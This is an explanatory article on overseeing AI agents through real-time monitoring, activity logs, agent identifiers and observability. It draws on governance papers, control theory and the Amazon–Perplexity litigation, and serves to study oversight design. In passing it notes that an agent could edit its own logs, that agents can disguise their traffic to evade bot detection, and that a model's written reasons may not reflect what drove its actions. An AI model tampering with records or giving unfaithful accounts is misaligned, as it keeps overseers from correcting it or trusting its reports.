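# Monitoring and Activity Logs as a Basis for AI Oversight

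## What monitoring and activity logs are

Monitoring and activity logging are two ways of finding out what an AI agent does in use. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction. Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens, so that a person or a program can intervene. An activity log is a record of selected inputs, outputs and actions of the agent, which someone can read afterwards. Many proposals for governing agents rely on one or the other, because people cannot correct behaviour they don't know about.

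Most agents today are large language models with tools attached. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of where AI and cryptocurrency technology meet, gives ChatGPT and Claude as familiar examples, since both can search the web through tool calls and send email for users. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, which rises as a system acts more directly in the world, pursues longer-range goals and needs less human instruction about how to reach them. By this measure, a system that plans and books a holiday has much more agency than an image classifier.

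A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Many papers call it scaffolding. The model writes text, and the harness carries out some of that text as actions. AutoGPT, an early harness, gave a model a high-level goal and had it repeatedly write some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that the harness determines a deployed agent's behaviour more than the model does, and that people can reconfigure a harness in hours. If they are right, testing a model before release can only partly show how an agent built on it will behave, because the tester does not know which tools and instructions other people will add. This is one reason the proposals concern agents in use.

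### A payment into the wrong account

Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to an AI agent and gives it access to a mailbox, the order records and a payment service. An email arrives from a supplier's address with an invoice and a new account number. The agent reads it and matches the invoice to an open order. It then starts a second agent, a sub-agent, to check the supplier. The sub-agent looks the company up in a public business register, finds it in good standing and reports that the supplier is genuine. The agent pays the invoice into the new account, which belongs to somebody else. Three weeks later, the supplier calls to ask for its money.

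Each step looks reasonable on its own. The sub-agent confirmed that the company exists, but not that the account belonged to it. The firm now wants to know whether someone forged the email or the agent garbled the account number, what the agent told the sub-agent to check, and whether the same thing has happened with other invoices. The story is invented, but the technology in it is already on sale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists payment services for agents from both Visa and Stripe.

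Several parties were involved in that payment. The firm, which gave the agent its instructions, is the user. It subscribes to the agent from a software company, which is the deployer because it operates the agent and serves it to users. A deployer can also do this with a model alone. A developer trains the model or builds the agent. Here an AI laboratory trained the model and the software company wrote the harness, so both are developers. The mail host, the business register and the bank are tool providers, which run outside services that the agent uses. The compute provider is the cloud company that supplies the hardware.

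When an AI agent causes a loss, blame can be hard to assign because several parties might have prevented it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the authority to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and without a record of what the agent received and did, an outsider has little basis for choosing between their accounts.

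### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assessed three measures for visibility, which they define as information about where, why and how agents are used, and who uses them. The measures are real-time monitoring, activity logs and agent identifiers. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests showing that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. Its form depends on the output, so an image can carry a watermark and a request to a bank's software can carry a line in its header. The designer also has to decide who can read the mark and whether it identifies a particular agent.

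An identifier can carry further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card might hold safety-test results for the underlying model, a list of the tools the agent can access, and the names of its user, developer and deployer. In their example, a regulator receives reports of an agent running a financial scam, takes the identifier from the transactions, finds the matching card and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. An identifier would have helped less with the misdirected invoice, because the bank would have learned only that a legitimate agent, acting for a legitimate firm, wanted to make a payment. The bank could still have used the identifier as a cue to ask a human at the firm for confirmation.

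Real-time monitoring could have stopped the money before it left. Since agents act quickly and in large numbers, software will do most of this work. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to breaches of clear rules, such as when an agent tries to use a tool outside its permissions, sensitive information leaks, or a user exceeds a usage cap. It can also flag unusual or large actions and hold them until the user approves, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Some patterns show up only across many agents. For instance, prices that move together may point to collusion between agents that each look innocent on their own.

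A monitor's weakness is that it catches only what a person or program can recognise as wrong at that moment. A rule that holds every payment to an account the firm has never used before would have caught the invoice, but a rule that holds payments above a certain sum would have let it through if the invoice was for an ordinary amount.

Activity logs let people review what an agent did after the fact. A log can cover the agent's exchanges with users and tools, its written reasoning, its use of memory and changes in its own state, in anything from a high-level summary to a full transcript. Investigators use logs to trace a harm to its source and to link it to a particular user's choices. Researchers can use them to learn how agents behave in practice, and deployers can use them to find new patterns for the monitor to look for. In the purchasing case, a good log would contain the email as the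 agent received it, the instruction to the sub-agent, the register's response and the payment request. The firm could then tell whether the email contained a false account number or the agent had copied the number wrongly, but it could not use the log to get the money back.

### Why monitoring and logging are separate choices

Monitoring and logging can each exist without the other, though people often mention them together. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a messaging service's moderation filter, which can delete a harmful message as soon as it triggers a rule, without storing anything. They compare logging to a chat log, which stores messages for later analysis but doesn't block them.

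The difference matters commercially because a business that feeds contracts and designs into an agent may refuse to let the deployer keep copies, yet accept a live check for abuse. Some cloud companies were already selling language models on those terms when Chan and colleagues wrote. In practice, however, monitoring is harder to separate from logging. Google's no-logging terms at the time still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours, and any monitor that looks for a pattern over several steps has to store the earlier steps until the later ones occur.

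Shavit and colleagues had linked monitoring and logging more closely. Their monitor is a second AI system that reviews the reasoning and actions a human has no time to read, and they list the retention of sensitive session data among the possible privacy risks of monitoring. So when a company says that it "monitors" its agents, that does not yet establish whether it will have any records to examine after an incident. Logs alone do not prevent bad payments, and a deployer that uses only a filter will stop some of them but have no record of the ones it missed.

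### The risks that the measures address

Chan and colleagues link the risks of agents to removing humans from the loop. An agent can take a string of consequential actions before any person notices, and what it can accomplish depends less on its user's skill than it did with earlier software.

Malicious use is the most obvious consequence. Fraud with forged invoices takes a person time and some skill, but a capable agent might write the emails, follow up on replies and move the money for hundreds of targets at once. More seriously, Chan and colleagues worry that agents could guide untrained groups through designing biological or chemical weapons. Enforcers need a way to trace an agent to the person who started it, and identifiers and logs are both meant to help with that.

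The firm in the example has a more ordinary problem, overreliance. It replaced a clerk, who might have phoned the supplier, with an agent. Users who lack expertise in a task may not notice that an agent is doing it badly, and once a business or public service depends on an agent, switching it off causes problems of its own. On this view, governments need to know how much people rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified, which they can't learn from any single firm's log.

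Other harms appear late or are spread across many cases. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that a company uses to find and hire the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later assesses how well they perform. Any bias may be hard to see in a single decision and become clear only across many companies and several years. Real-time monitoring is nearly useless for detecting this kind of bias, which is a strong reason to keep logs long after the agent stops running.

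Agents also affect each other. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading programs fell into a destabilising feedback loop, and agents could do the same elsewhere. Agents built on the same model may also share the same flaws. If a thousand firms use the same purchasing agent, one well-made forgery may work on all of them, but each firm's log would show only a single bad payment. An overseer would have to compare the logs to see the attack.

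Sub-agents add points of failure within a single task, and anyone who wants to stop an agent may also have to find and stop its sub-agents. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Drawing on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether a sub-agent owes disclosures only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top of the chain. In the purchasing example, the sub-agent reported only to the agent, and nobody at the firm saw how little it had checked.

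### Where the proposals came from

The OpenAI white paper includes early versions of all three ideas among its seven suggested practices. Shavit and colleagues proposed that deployers give users a ledger of the agent's actions, that a second AI system review the agent's conduct, and that each agent carry a unique identifier, similar to a business registration. They offered these proposals for a discussion of baseline good practice and said they did not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. The 2024 paper developed the measures further by comparing how much each version would reveal and how intrusive it would be.

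Kolt, a law professor who co-wrote that paper, supplied a theory for monitoring and logs. Economists have long studied what happens when a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it, and monitoring is a standard remedy for that gap in information. Monitoring AI agents is easier than monitoring people in that developers can design them to record their own activity automatically, but harder in that they work at a speed and scale human supervisors cannot match. Kolt also warns that monitoring identifies problems but does not punish or prevent them. This is truer of a log than of a live filter that can hold back a payment.

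Later work has made similar proposals. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) urged governments to support identifiers and the analysis of agents' logs. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check for agents that handle money, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. It covers who operates the agent, what logs it produces and who can revoke its authority. The infrastructure for such checks is less advanced than the proposals, and as of August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still describes identity registries for agents in open environments as largely immature.

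Chan and colleagues called for further study of these measures rather than immediate adoption. Their main concerns were that a record of what an agent does for someone can amount to a record of that person's life, and that the measures could give considerable power to the few companies that operate agents or the hardware they run on.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also assumes that someone can observe the agent. It focuses on deployers, who can see an agent's inputs and outputs because they run it, and who in 2024 provided the only access to the most capable models. Users can also run agents themselves, and Chan concedes in a blog post of the same title, which summarises the paper, that visibility is then much more difficult to obtain. In May 2026 Hu and Rong made this an objection, writing that proposals that rely on monitoring or activity logs, among which they cited the 2024 paper,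 "presuppose observability that may not exist". Observability is the degree to which an overseer can recover what an agent did from the records available. Hu and Rong were writing about agents on decentralised infrastructure, some of which even the machines' administrators cannot inspect. If the purchasing agent had run there, the supplier would still have telephoned, but the firm might have had little to examine beyond its mailbox and a bank statement.

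## What observability is and what oversight needs from it

Observability is a term from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, distinguished a system's inputs and outputs, which have a concrete physical meaning, from its state, which nobody can measure directly. The state is the minimum information about a system's past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. For a body moving under Newton's laws, the state is its present position and momentum. A system is observable if someone who knows how it works can recover its state from its outputs.

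### Position, velocity and the rank condition

In the simplest version, time moves in steps, the instruments are perfect and nothing acts on the system from outside:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describe the state at step t, and y(t) is what the instruments read. The matrix A turns each state into the next one, and the matrix C picks out the part that the instruments register. The observer knows A and C and wants to find x(0), which determines all later states. The first reading equals Cx(0), the second CAx(0), the third CA²x(0) and so on, so each reading supplies equations for x(0). Stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning it has n independent rows, enough to solve for n unknowns. If the rank is lower, readings after the nth add no independent equations.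 Stanford's *Observability and state estimation* (2009), a set of lecture notes, derives this from the fact that every higher power of A is a linear combination of the powers already in the stack.

For example, the state of a trolley rolling along a straight track at constant speed consists of its position and velocity. Each second the position grows by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the instrument measures position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2. The first reading gives the position, and the difference between the first two gives the velocity.

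If a speedometer replaces the position sensor, C becomes (0, 1), CA is also (0, 1), and the rank is 1. Trolleys at the 10-metre and 500-metre marks, both moving at 2 metres per second, produce the same readings of 2, 2, 2 however long the observer watches. According to the Stanford notes, no signal processing can recover the state in such a case. To find the trolley's position, the observer needs a different instrument.

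The right instrument can also fail if someone reads it at the wrong times. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, consider a particle that swings back and forth while a sensor samples its position. Two samples are normally enough to work out the velocity. But if the samples come exactly half a cycle apart and the particle is passing the centre at each one, every reading is zero, the same as for a particle at rest there.

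Real instruments are noisy, so observability is a matter of degree. More readings usually reduce the error in estimating a system's starting state. But if the system's motions die away, later readings contain less and less information about that state, so the error never reaches zero even with endless readings.

### From machines to agents

Nobody can write down A and C for an AI agent. Its state would have to include the text in the model's context window, its stored memories and the unfinished tasks of its sub-agents, and no known equations describe how all that changes. Applying observability to agents is therefore an analogy. The idea that two different situations can look the same from outside still applies, because it doesn't depend on matrices. Kalman pointed out that E. F. Moore had found the same abstract facts for finite automata, machines with a limited number of states, by asking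 which machines no single experiment could tell apart.

A record of an agent's activity is enough to answer a question only if no two possible histories with different answers would leave the same record. Researchers on fault diagnosis already apply this kind of test to one question, whether a fault has occurred. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) defines a system as not diagnosable if, however long the observer waits after a fault, some faulty run and some fault-free run leave identical traces.

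Observability therefore depends on the question being asked. From the speedometer, we can tell how fast the trolley is going and how far it travelled between the third second and the tenth, but not where it is. Calling an agent "fully logged" means very little unless we specify which question the logs should answer.

If "possible" covers every history one can imagine, almost no record would be enough to settle a question, since somebody could have tampered with the log, the mailbox and the bank's computers all at once. In practice, investigators set aside far-fetched histories. Which ones they can reasonably set aside depends on the case, and in particular on whether anyone had both a motive and the ability to change the record.

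The same ambiguity can be useful. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, pairs diagnosis with its dual, opacity, which aims to ensure that an observer can never infer that a secret event has happened. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) describes opacity as plausible deniability. A firm might accept a log that lets the deployer tell that its agent paid a new account, but not what the firm bought or at what price. Anyone designing a log is choosing what observers can learn from it, and a careful designer also chooses what to keep hidden.

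### Four questions about the misdirected payment

The firm whose purchasing agent paid a supplier's invoice into a stranger's account first wants to know what happened. Its bank statement would look the same whether the email gave a false account number or the agent garbled the correct one, so the firm also needs the email as the agent received it. Even the email would not show whether a thief forged it or sent it from the supplier's real mailbox. To find that out, someone would need the login records of the supplier's mail host, a company the firm has never dealt with.

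The firm also wants to know who is responsible. Suppose the agent once had a rule to ask for approval before paying a new account, but the rule was removed. An employee might have switched it off, or the software company might have shipped an update without it. A log of the agent's actions would look the same either way, so the firm also needs a record of who changed the settings. Who should bear the loss also depends on contracts and the law.

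Whether a firm can tell from its records that an agent broke a rule depends on how the rule is written. A bank statement is enough to check a limit on the size of payments. To check a rule that a human must approve every new payee, the firm needs a list of past payees and a record of approvals. It also needs some assurance that approvals are always recorded, because otherwise a missing entry could mean that someone gave approval by phone. If the rule is that the agent must take reasonable care, two people can agree about everything in the log and still disagree about whether the agent followed the rule.

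Why the agent paid is the hardest of the four questions, partly because "why" has two meanings. If the firm is asking what in the agent's surroundings led to the payment, a good log can provide much of the answer by showing that the email contained a false number and that the sub-agent was instructed to check that the company existed. If the firm is asking what went on inside the model, the question is about explainability, which Chan and colleagues distinguish from visibility and define as whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output. The log might contain a line in which the agent wrote that the supplier was verified. The agent may have relied on the check, or it may have written the same line because such lines usually come before payments, and would have paid whatever the check had found.

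In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen discusses a similar worry about people, that experts who have to justify themselves in public will record reasons other than their real ones. Nguyen thinks a worse outcome is possible, in which closely watched experts start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow and so lose much of the value of their expertise. Although the argument is about humans, it suggests that a model trained to write explanations that reviewers like might produce them whether or not they match what drove its actions.

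### Logs, metrics and traces

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for working out what is happening inside a running program from the data it emits. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a company's staff about their own AI governance product, contrasts observability with monitoring, which in this usage only establishes whether a system is working. The data come in three kinds. Logs are records of individual events, such as a tool call or an error. Metrics are quantities that engineers track over time, such as delay or cost. A trace links the steps of one task, called spans, into a tree.

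On the day of the bad payment, the purchasing agent's metrics would probably have looked normal, with the usual number of invoices paid at the usual cost. Its log would have contained the payment request among thousands of other entries. A trace would have grouped the agent's steps under the task of processing this invoice: reading an email, matching an order, starting a sub-agent and making a payment. The sub-agent's only step, a search in a business register, would have been nested under the step that started it. Someone reading the trace could see quite quickly that no step had checked the account.

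Naik and colleagues write that observability provides "immutable ground truth", which is too strong. A trace contains only the steps that somebody wrote code to record, and any reasoning in it is text that the model produced, which may not have caused the agent's actions. A firm can buy an observability product, keep every trace and still be in the position of the observer with the speedometer. The same paper also calls observability descriptive and governance prescriptive, which is easier to defend.

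### Eight conditions for oversight

The four questions also show that a scheme for overseeing agents needs coverage, sufficient content, attribution, integrity, timeliness, access, the capacity to interpret and the power to act. It can fail if any one of these is missing. Hu and Rong's objection lists only four presuppositions.

Coverage means recording the events that bear on the question. If the sub-agent runs on another company's service and returns only its final answer, the firm's log has a gap where the mistake occurred. An employee running an unapproved agent on a laptop is a worse case, because there is no log in which to notice a gap. Coverage has to be measured from outside the log, since the log has no entries for the events it missed.

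A log entry needs enough detail to show what the agent did. "Supplier check: passed" records that a sub-agent checked a supplier, but the entry would be the same whether the sub-agent had confirmed the account number or only the company's name. Records also need to be made often enough. A system that copies an agent's files every midnight will miss any file the agent creates and deletes in the afternoon.

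Attribution connects an action to a particular agent, and the agent to a person or company. It often fails for mundane reasons, such as shared logins. If a firm's twelve agents use one login at the bank, the bank's records show that the firm paid, but not which agent sent the request or who gave it the task.

Integrity means that the record has not changed since it was made. If the software company can edit its log after a complaint, it can make a careless agent's record look the same as a careful one's, so the log can no longer settle any question in which the company has an interest. The agent may also be able to edit the log if the harness keeps it in a folder that the agent can write to. Cryptographic techniques can make later changes detectable, but they can't show that an entry was false from the start.

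Fault diagnosis has an exact version of timeliness, which is that the observer can always determine within a finite delay that a fault has occurred. A finite delay can still be useless. *Runtime Verification* gives the example of a system in which every faulty run eventually produces a telltale signal but may look normal for any length of time first, so the observer is certain to find out but cannot know when. How quickly a scheme must detect a fault depends on what the overseer hopes to do about it. In the purchasing case, the telltale signal was the supplier's phone call after three weeks, which came too late to stop the payment but in time to correct the agent's instructions.

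Access is a problem when different parties each hold part of the evidence. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call knowledge that is spread among the members of a group distributed knowledge. The bank knows who opened the stranger's account, the software company has the agent's transcript, and the mail host knows where the email came from. Together they may know exactly what happened, although none of them knows it alone. Oversight that relies on this evidence fails if nobody is entitled to combine it, or if an investigator has to rely on the company under investigation to hand over its own part.

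Someone must then be able to make sense of the record. Kolt worries about agents' speed and scale, and that their decisions may be uninterpretable. But even when each decision is easy to follow, there can be too many for an overseer to review. If an agent pays 400 invoices a day and each payment leaves ten pages of transcript, that is 4,000 pages a day. If one of those payments goes wrong, an auditor who reads the transcripts of 20 picked at random has a 5% chance of reading the one for that payment.

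Finally, the overseer needs the power to act. Control theory treats the ability to influence a system as a property separate from observability, called controllability. Kalman describes an electrical circuit in which one quantity responds to the applied voltage but has no effect on the measured current, while another affects the current but does not respond to the voltage. An overseer who can read every entry in an agent's log, but cannot suspend the agent, recover the money or penalise anyone, is in the second situation, able to observe the agent but not control it.

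### The case that seeing is not enough

Much of the writing on transparency assumes that observing a system produces insight, which gives people the knowledge they need to hold it to account. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes the fullest case against this assumption. It sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, several of which apply directly to logs.

An organisation that has to share its records can hide an incriminating page by printing everything and leaving the reader to search hundreds of reams of paper. Exposure may also change nothing if the exposed party has no reason to fear it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for transparency. Even full access does not guarantee understanding. When Google's photo app put a racist label on pictures of Black people, the company's engineers could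 inspect the whole system but could not say precisely where the problem arose. Systems also change, so even a complete disclosure of code and training data describes a system only at one point in time.

These points rest on a more general claim. Ananny and Crawford regard an algorithmic system as an assemblage of people, institutions and code. Its effects come from the relations among these parts, so an overseer has to look across the system instead of inside any one part. In the purchasing case, for example, the loss came from the combination of an agent that paid without asking anyone, a register that lists companies but not their bank accounts, a payment service that accepted the instruction, and a firm that no longer employed the clerk who might have phoned. Even a perfect transcript of the agent would show only some of these causes.

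The eight conditions account for part of the critique. The reams of paper are a case where observers cannot interpret what they are given, and the data brokers are a case where observers lack the power to act. Ananny and Crawford's further point, that what observers see depends on their tools and viewpoint, still stands. If anything, the question-relative test supports it, because someone has to decide what to record before anything has gone wrong, and the log will be of little use for questions that nobody thought of.

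None of this is a reason to give up on observing AI systems. Ananny and Crawford allow that access to a system's code may be necessary for holding it accountable, and deny only that it is sufficient. Chan and colleagues disagree with them less than the two papers' titles suggest. They call measures for visibility "a necessary feature" of any framework for governing agents, but do not claim that these measures are enough.

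Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, accept the critique and try to build on it in their work on online platforms. They prefer "observability" to "transparency" because it directs attention to the conditions under which outsiders can observe anything. Platforms change too often for occasional audits, so observation has to be continuous, and it needs institutions with the skill to interpret the results. They point to a unit of Germany's cartel office that makes petrol stations report their prices in real time so that apps can publish them. Where no legal framework protects outside observers, a company can try to stop them, as Facebook did when it sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its ad targeting. These points seem to apply at least as strongly to agents, because people can reconfigure a harness so quickly.

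Rieder and Hofmann also adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's point that transparency is not by itself accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. They therefore present observability as a means of regulation, not an alternative to it. There is a real risk of confusing the two, since transparency policy has often distracted from firmer regulation of behaviour, according to *Outside the Black Box*.

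The claim that observability is necessary also needs some qualification, because some safeguards work without it. A spending cap at the bank limits what a purchasing agent can lose even if no one is monitoring it, and a law that made firms bear every loss their agents cause would not require a transcript of the agent's reasoning. But under either measure, the firm might not know that its agent had asked the sub-agent the wrong question, and the next forged invoice below the cap would also go through.

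## Who can see an agent's activity

An agent's work passes through several companies' computers, and each company can see only what passes through its own. A vantage point is a place in this chain where someone can see part of the activity. The table covers the agent that paid a supplier's invoice into a stranger's account. The agent ran on servers that the software company rented and used a model that an AI laboratory served over the internet.

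| Vantage point | What the party there can see | What it cannot see | Why it might or might not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the software company) | The email as the agent received it, the instruction to the sub-agent, the register's answer, the payment request | Who really sent the email, who owns the new account | Wants to fix its product and answer complaints, but some customers forbid it to keep copies |
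| Model developer (the AI laboratory) | The text the harness sent to the model, and the model's replies | Whether the harness made the payment, often who the end customer is | Looks for misuse, but an ordinary invoice gives it no cause for suspicion |
| Tool providers (the firm's bank, the business register) | Bank: login, amount, account number. Register: a search for a company's name | The email, the agent's reasoning, often whether a person or an agent made the request | The bank looks for fraud, while the register has little reason to look |
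| Compute provider (the cloud company) | Who rents the machines, how heavily they run, how much data they send | Normally, the content of any task | Watches for unpaid bills and attacks, but customers expect it not to read their data |
| User's own machines (the firm) | The mailbox, the order records, the bank statement | The agent's steps, unless the deployer shares them | Has the most to lose, but suspects nothing until the supplier calls |
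| Other parties (the supplier, the thief's bank) | Supplier: an unpaid invoice. Thief's bank: a deposit, and the name on the account | Anything the agent did | The supplier wants its money, while the thief's bank sees an ordinary deposit |

The deployer has the widest view because every input and output passes through its systems, whether or not it keeps them. But it may share very little of what it sees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Ten gave users a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. The documentation for many of the business products did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

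An AI laboratory that serves a model through an API, an interface for other companies' software, is also a deployer, but only of the model. It can still learn a lot, since the harness usually has to resend the history of a task with each request, but it doesn't learn what the harness did with the reply. A reply that calls for paying an invoice looks the same to the laboratory whether the harness sent the money, asked an employee first or was only running a test. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose between different companies' models, which can divide information about an agent's activity among more companies. But most of the 30 rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a few companies can see part of what most prominent agents do.

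A tool provider sees little beyond the requests that reach its own service. The business register's staff, for example, could not have known that somebody would treat an answer about a company as evidence about a bank account. Chan and colleagues think the tool provider's logs are better for studying the tool's effects, and the deployer's logs are better for studying how the tool changes the agent's behaviour.

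How much of an agent's activity is visible from the user's own computer depends on where the agent runs. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent called the Assistant. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that when the Assistant shops, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with the shop, so the user's computer handles that whole exchange. Perplexity sees the screenshots, and the shop sees what looks like a customer browsing.

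Users may not know how much data leaves their machines. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports on a proposed class action from 27 November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the Comet browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history and while they were not using the Assistant. No court has ruled on the allegation.

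Spending more on logging does not give a company all the records of its agents' activity. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that a bank that logged every step of its agents' work would still lack the data held by other companies, which do not share it.

### Agent identifiers and agent cards

Even if all the companies in the table handed over their records, someone would still have to match them up. The bank's log shows a payment from the firm's login, the register's log shows a search from an internet address at a cloud company, and the software company's log shows a task number that nobody else uses. The credentials that programs already carry are not much help. An OAuth token, for example, lets a program act on someone's account at a particular service. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), it cannot link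 an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another, or a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it.

An agent identifier could provide that link. The software company would give the purchasing agent a unique string and attach it to the agent's requests. The sub-agent would get its own string and a pointer to the purchasing agent's. The register would log the sub-agent's string and pointer, the bank would log the purchasing agent's string, and an investigator with both logs could connect the search to the payment.

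This works only if the identifier is specific enough. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident history. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. A mark that means only "an AI agent did this" would satisfy a rule that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, but an investigator could not use it to find which of a million sessions to examine.

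Links between instances matter most when there are many instances. In an example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user tells an AI system to run an influence campaign, and the system starts a separate instance for each target. An investigator who found one of the resulting conversations could follow its ID back to the original instance.

Chan and colleagues suggest focusing identifiers on significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for computing power above some threshold. An identifier's format also affects how well it works. A determined user can often strip the watermark from an image, but a bank can refuse a request that arrives without the right header.

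*IDs for AI Systems* distinguishes parties that receive an ID when they deal with the agent, such as the bank or another agent, from auditors and regulators who get it later from records. They don't all need to see the same information. The bank might need to know which firm the agent works for, while the business register might not.

An agent card can also list the system's earlier incidents, the agent's goal and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it. If the purchasing agent's card had listed permission to pay only accounts the firm had used before, the bank could have checked the payment against the card and stopped it. But listing goals and permissions also shows the bank how the firm runs its purchasing, and including the agent's instructions could reveal much more.

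An unprotected identifier is easy to fake, since a header is only a line of text. *IDs for AI Systems* considers attackers who alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent an ID in a reputable deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to an agent of their own. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration in transit. A digital signature exposes an invented ID, provided the recipient knows which public key belongs to the deployer. To stop people from reusing a genuine ID, the deployer has to bind it cryptographically to the output it accompanies.

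Even then, a signature proves only who made a claim. A careless deployer could sign a card saying its agent had passed every safety test. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent bodies may have to certify identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites. The comparison is encouraging because the non-profit Let's Encrypt made website certificates free and automatic and helped make encrypted connections common. But a website certificate mainly confirms who controls an address, and anyone who vouched for the safety claims on an agent card would have to check much more.

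Anything that lets an investigator join two logs also lets anyone else who holds both logs join them. If one agent with a permanent identifier books someone's clinic appointments and hotel rooms, the clinic and the hotel could work out that they share a customer. An ID that changes with each session limits this, but it also makes it harder to spot an agent that misbehaves across many sessions. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that an agent's actions should be traceable to a responsible party throughout its existence, though people should still be able to speak anonymously online. It concedes that society is "nowhere near" having the infrastructure for this.

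### Whether agents must identify themselves

Few agents are easy to recognise. Of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only 7 had published stable internet addresses and user-agent strings, the short lines of text that identify software to a website. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, so their traffic looked human. The maker of the agent Browser Use advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

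Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

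A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the Assistant from the site. Perplexity appealed, with support from several digital-rights and technology groups, including Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI, which both joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted the ban. It reasoned that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user's browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, had communicated with Amazon. It therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

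Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then continued in the district court with an amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December the judge cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

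The courts have not decided whether an agent has to identify itself. The August ruling makes it harder to use anti-hacking law to force agents to do so, at least agents built like Comet. The result could be different if a company's own servers contacted the shop or if the company controlled the user's login. Amazon can write a identification requirement into its terms of service, as the appeals court noted in a footnote (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). But to enforce it against an agent whose traffic looks like an ordinary browser's, Amazon first has to detect the agent.

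Both companies have a point. A shop must be able to recognise agents to take extra care with them, for example by asking a human to confirm a large order, but it can also use that ability to shut them out for commercial reasons. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, thinks that websites need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but that they will overclaim any such power the law gives them.

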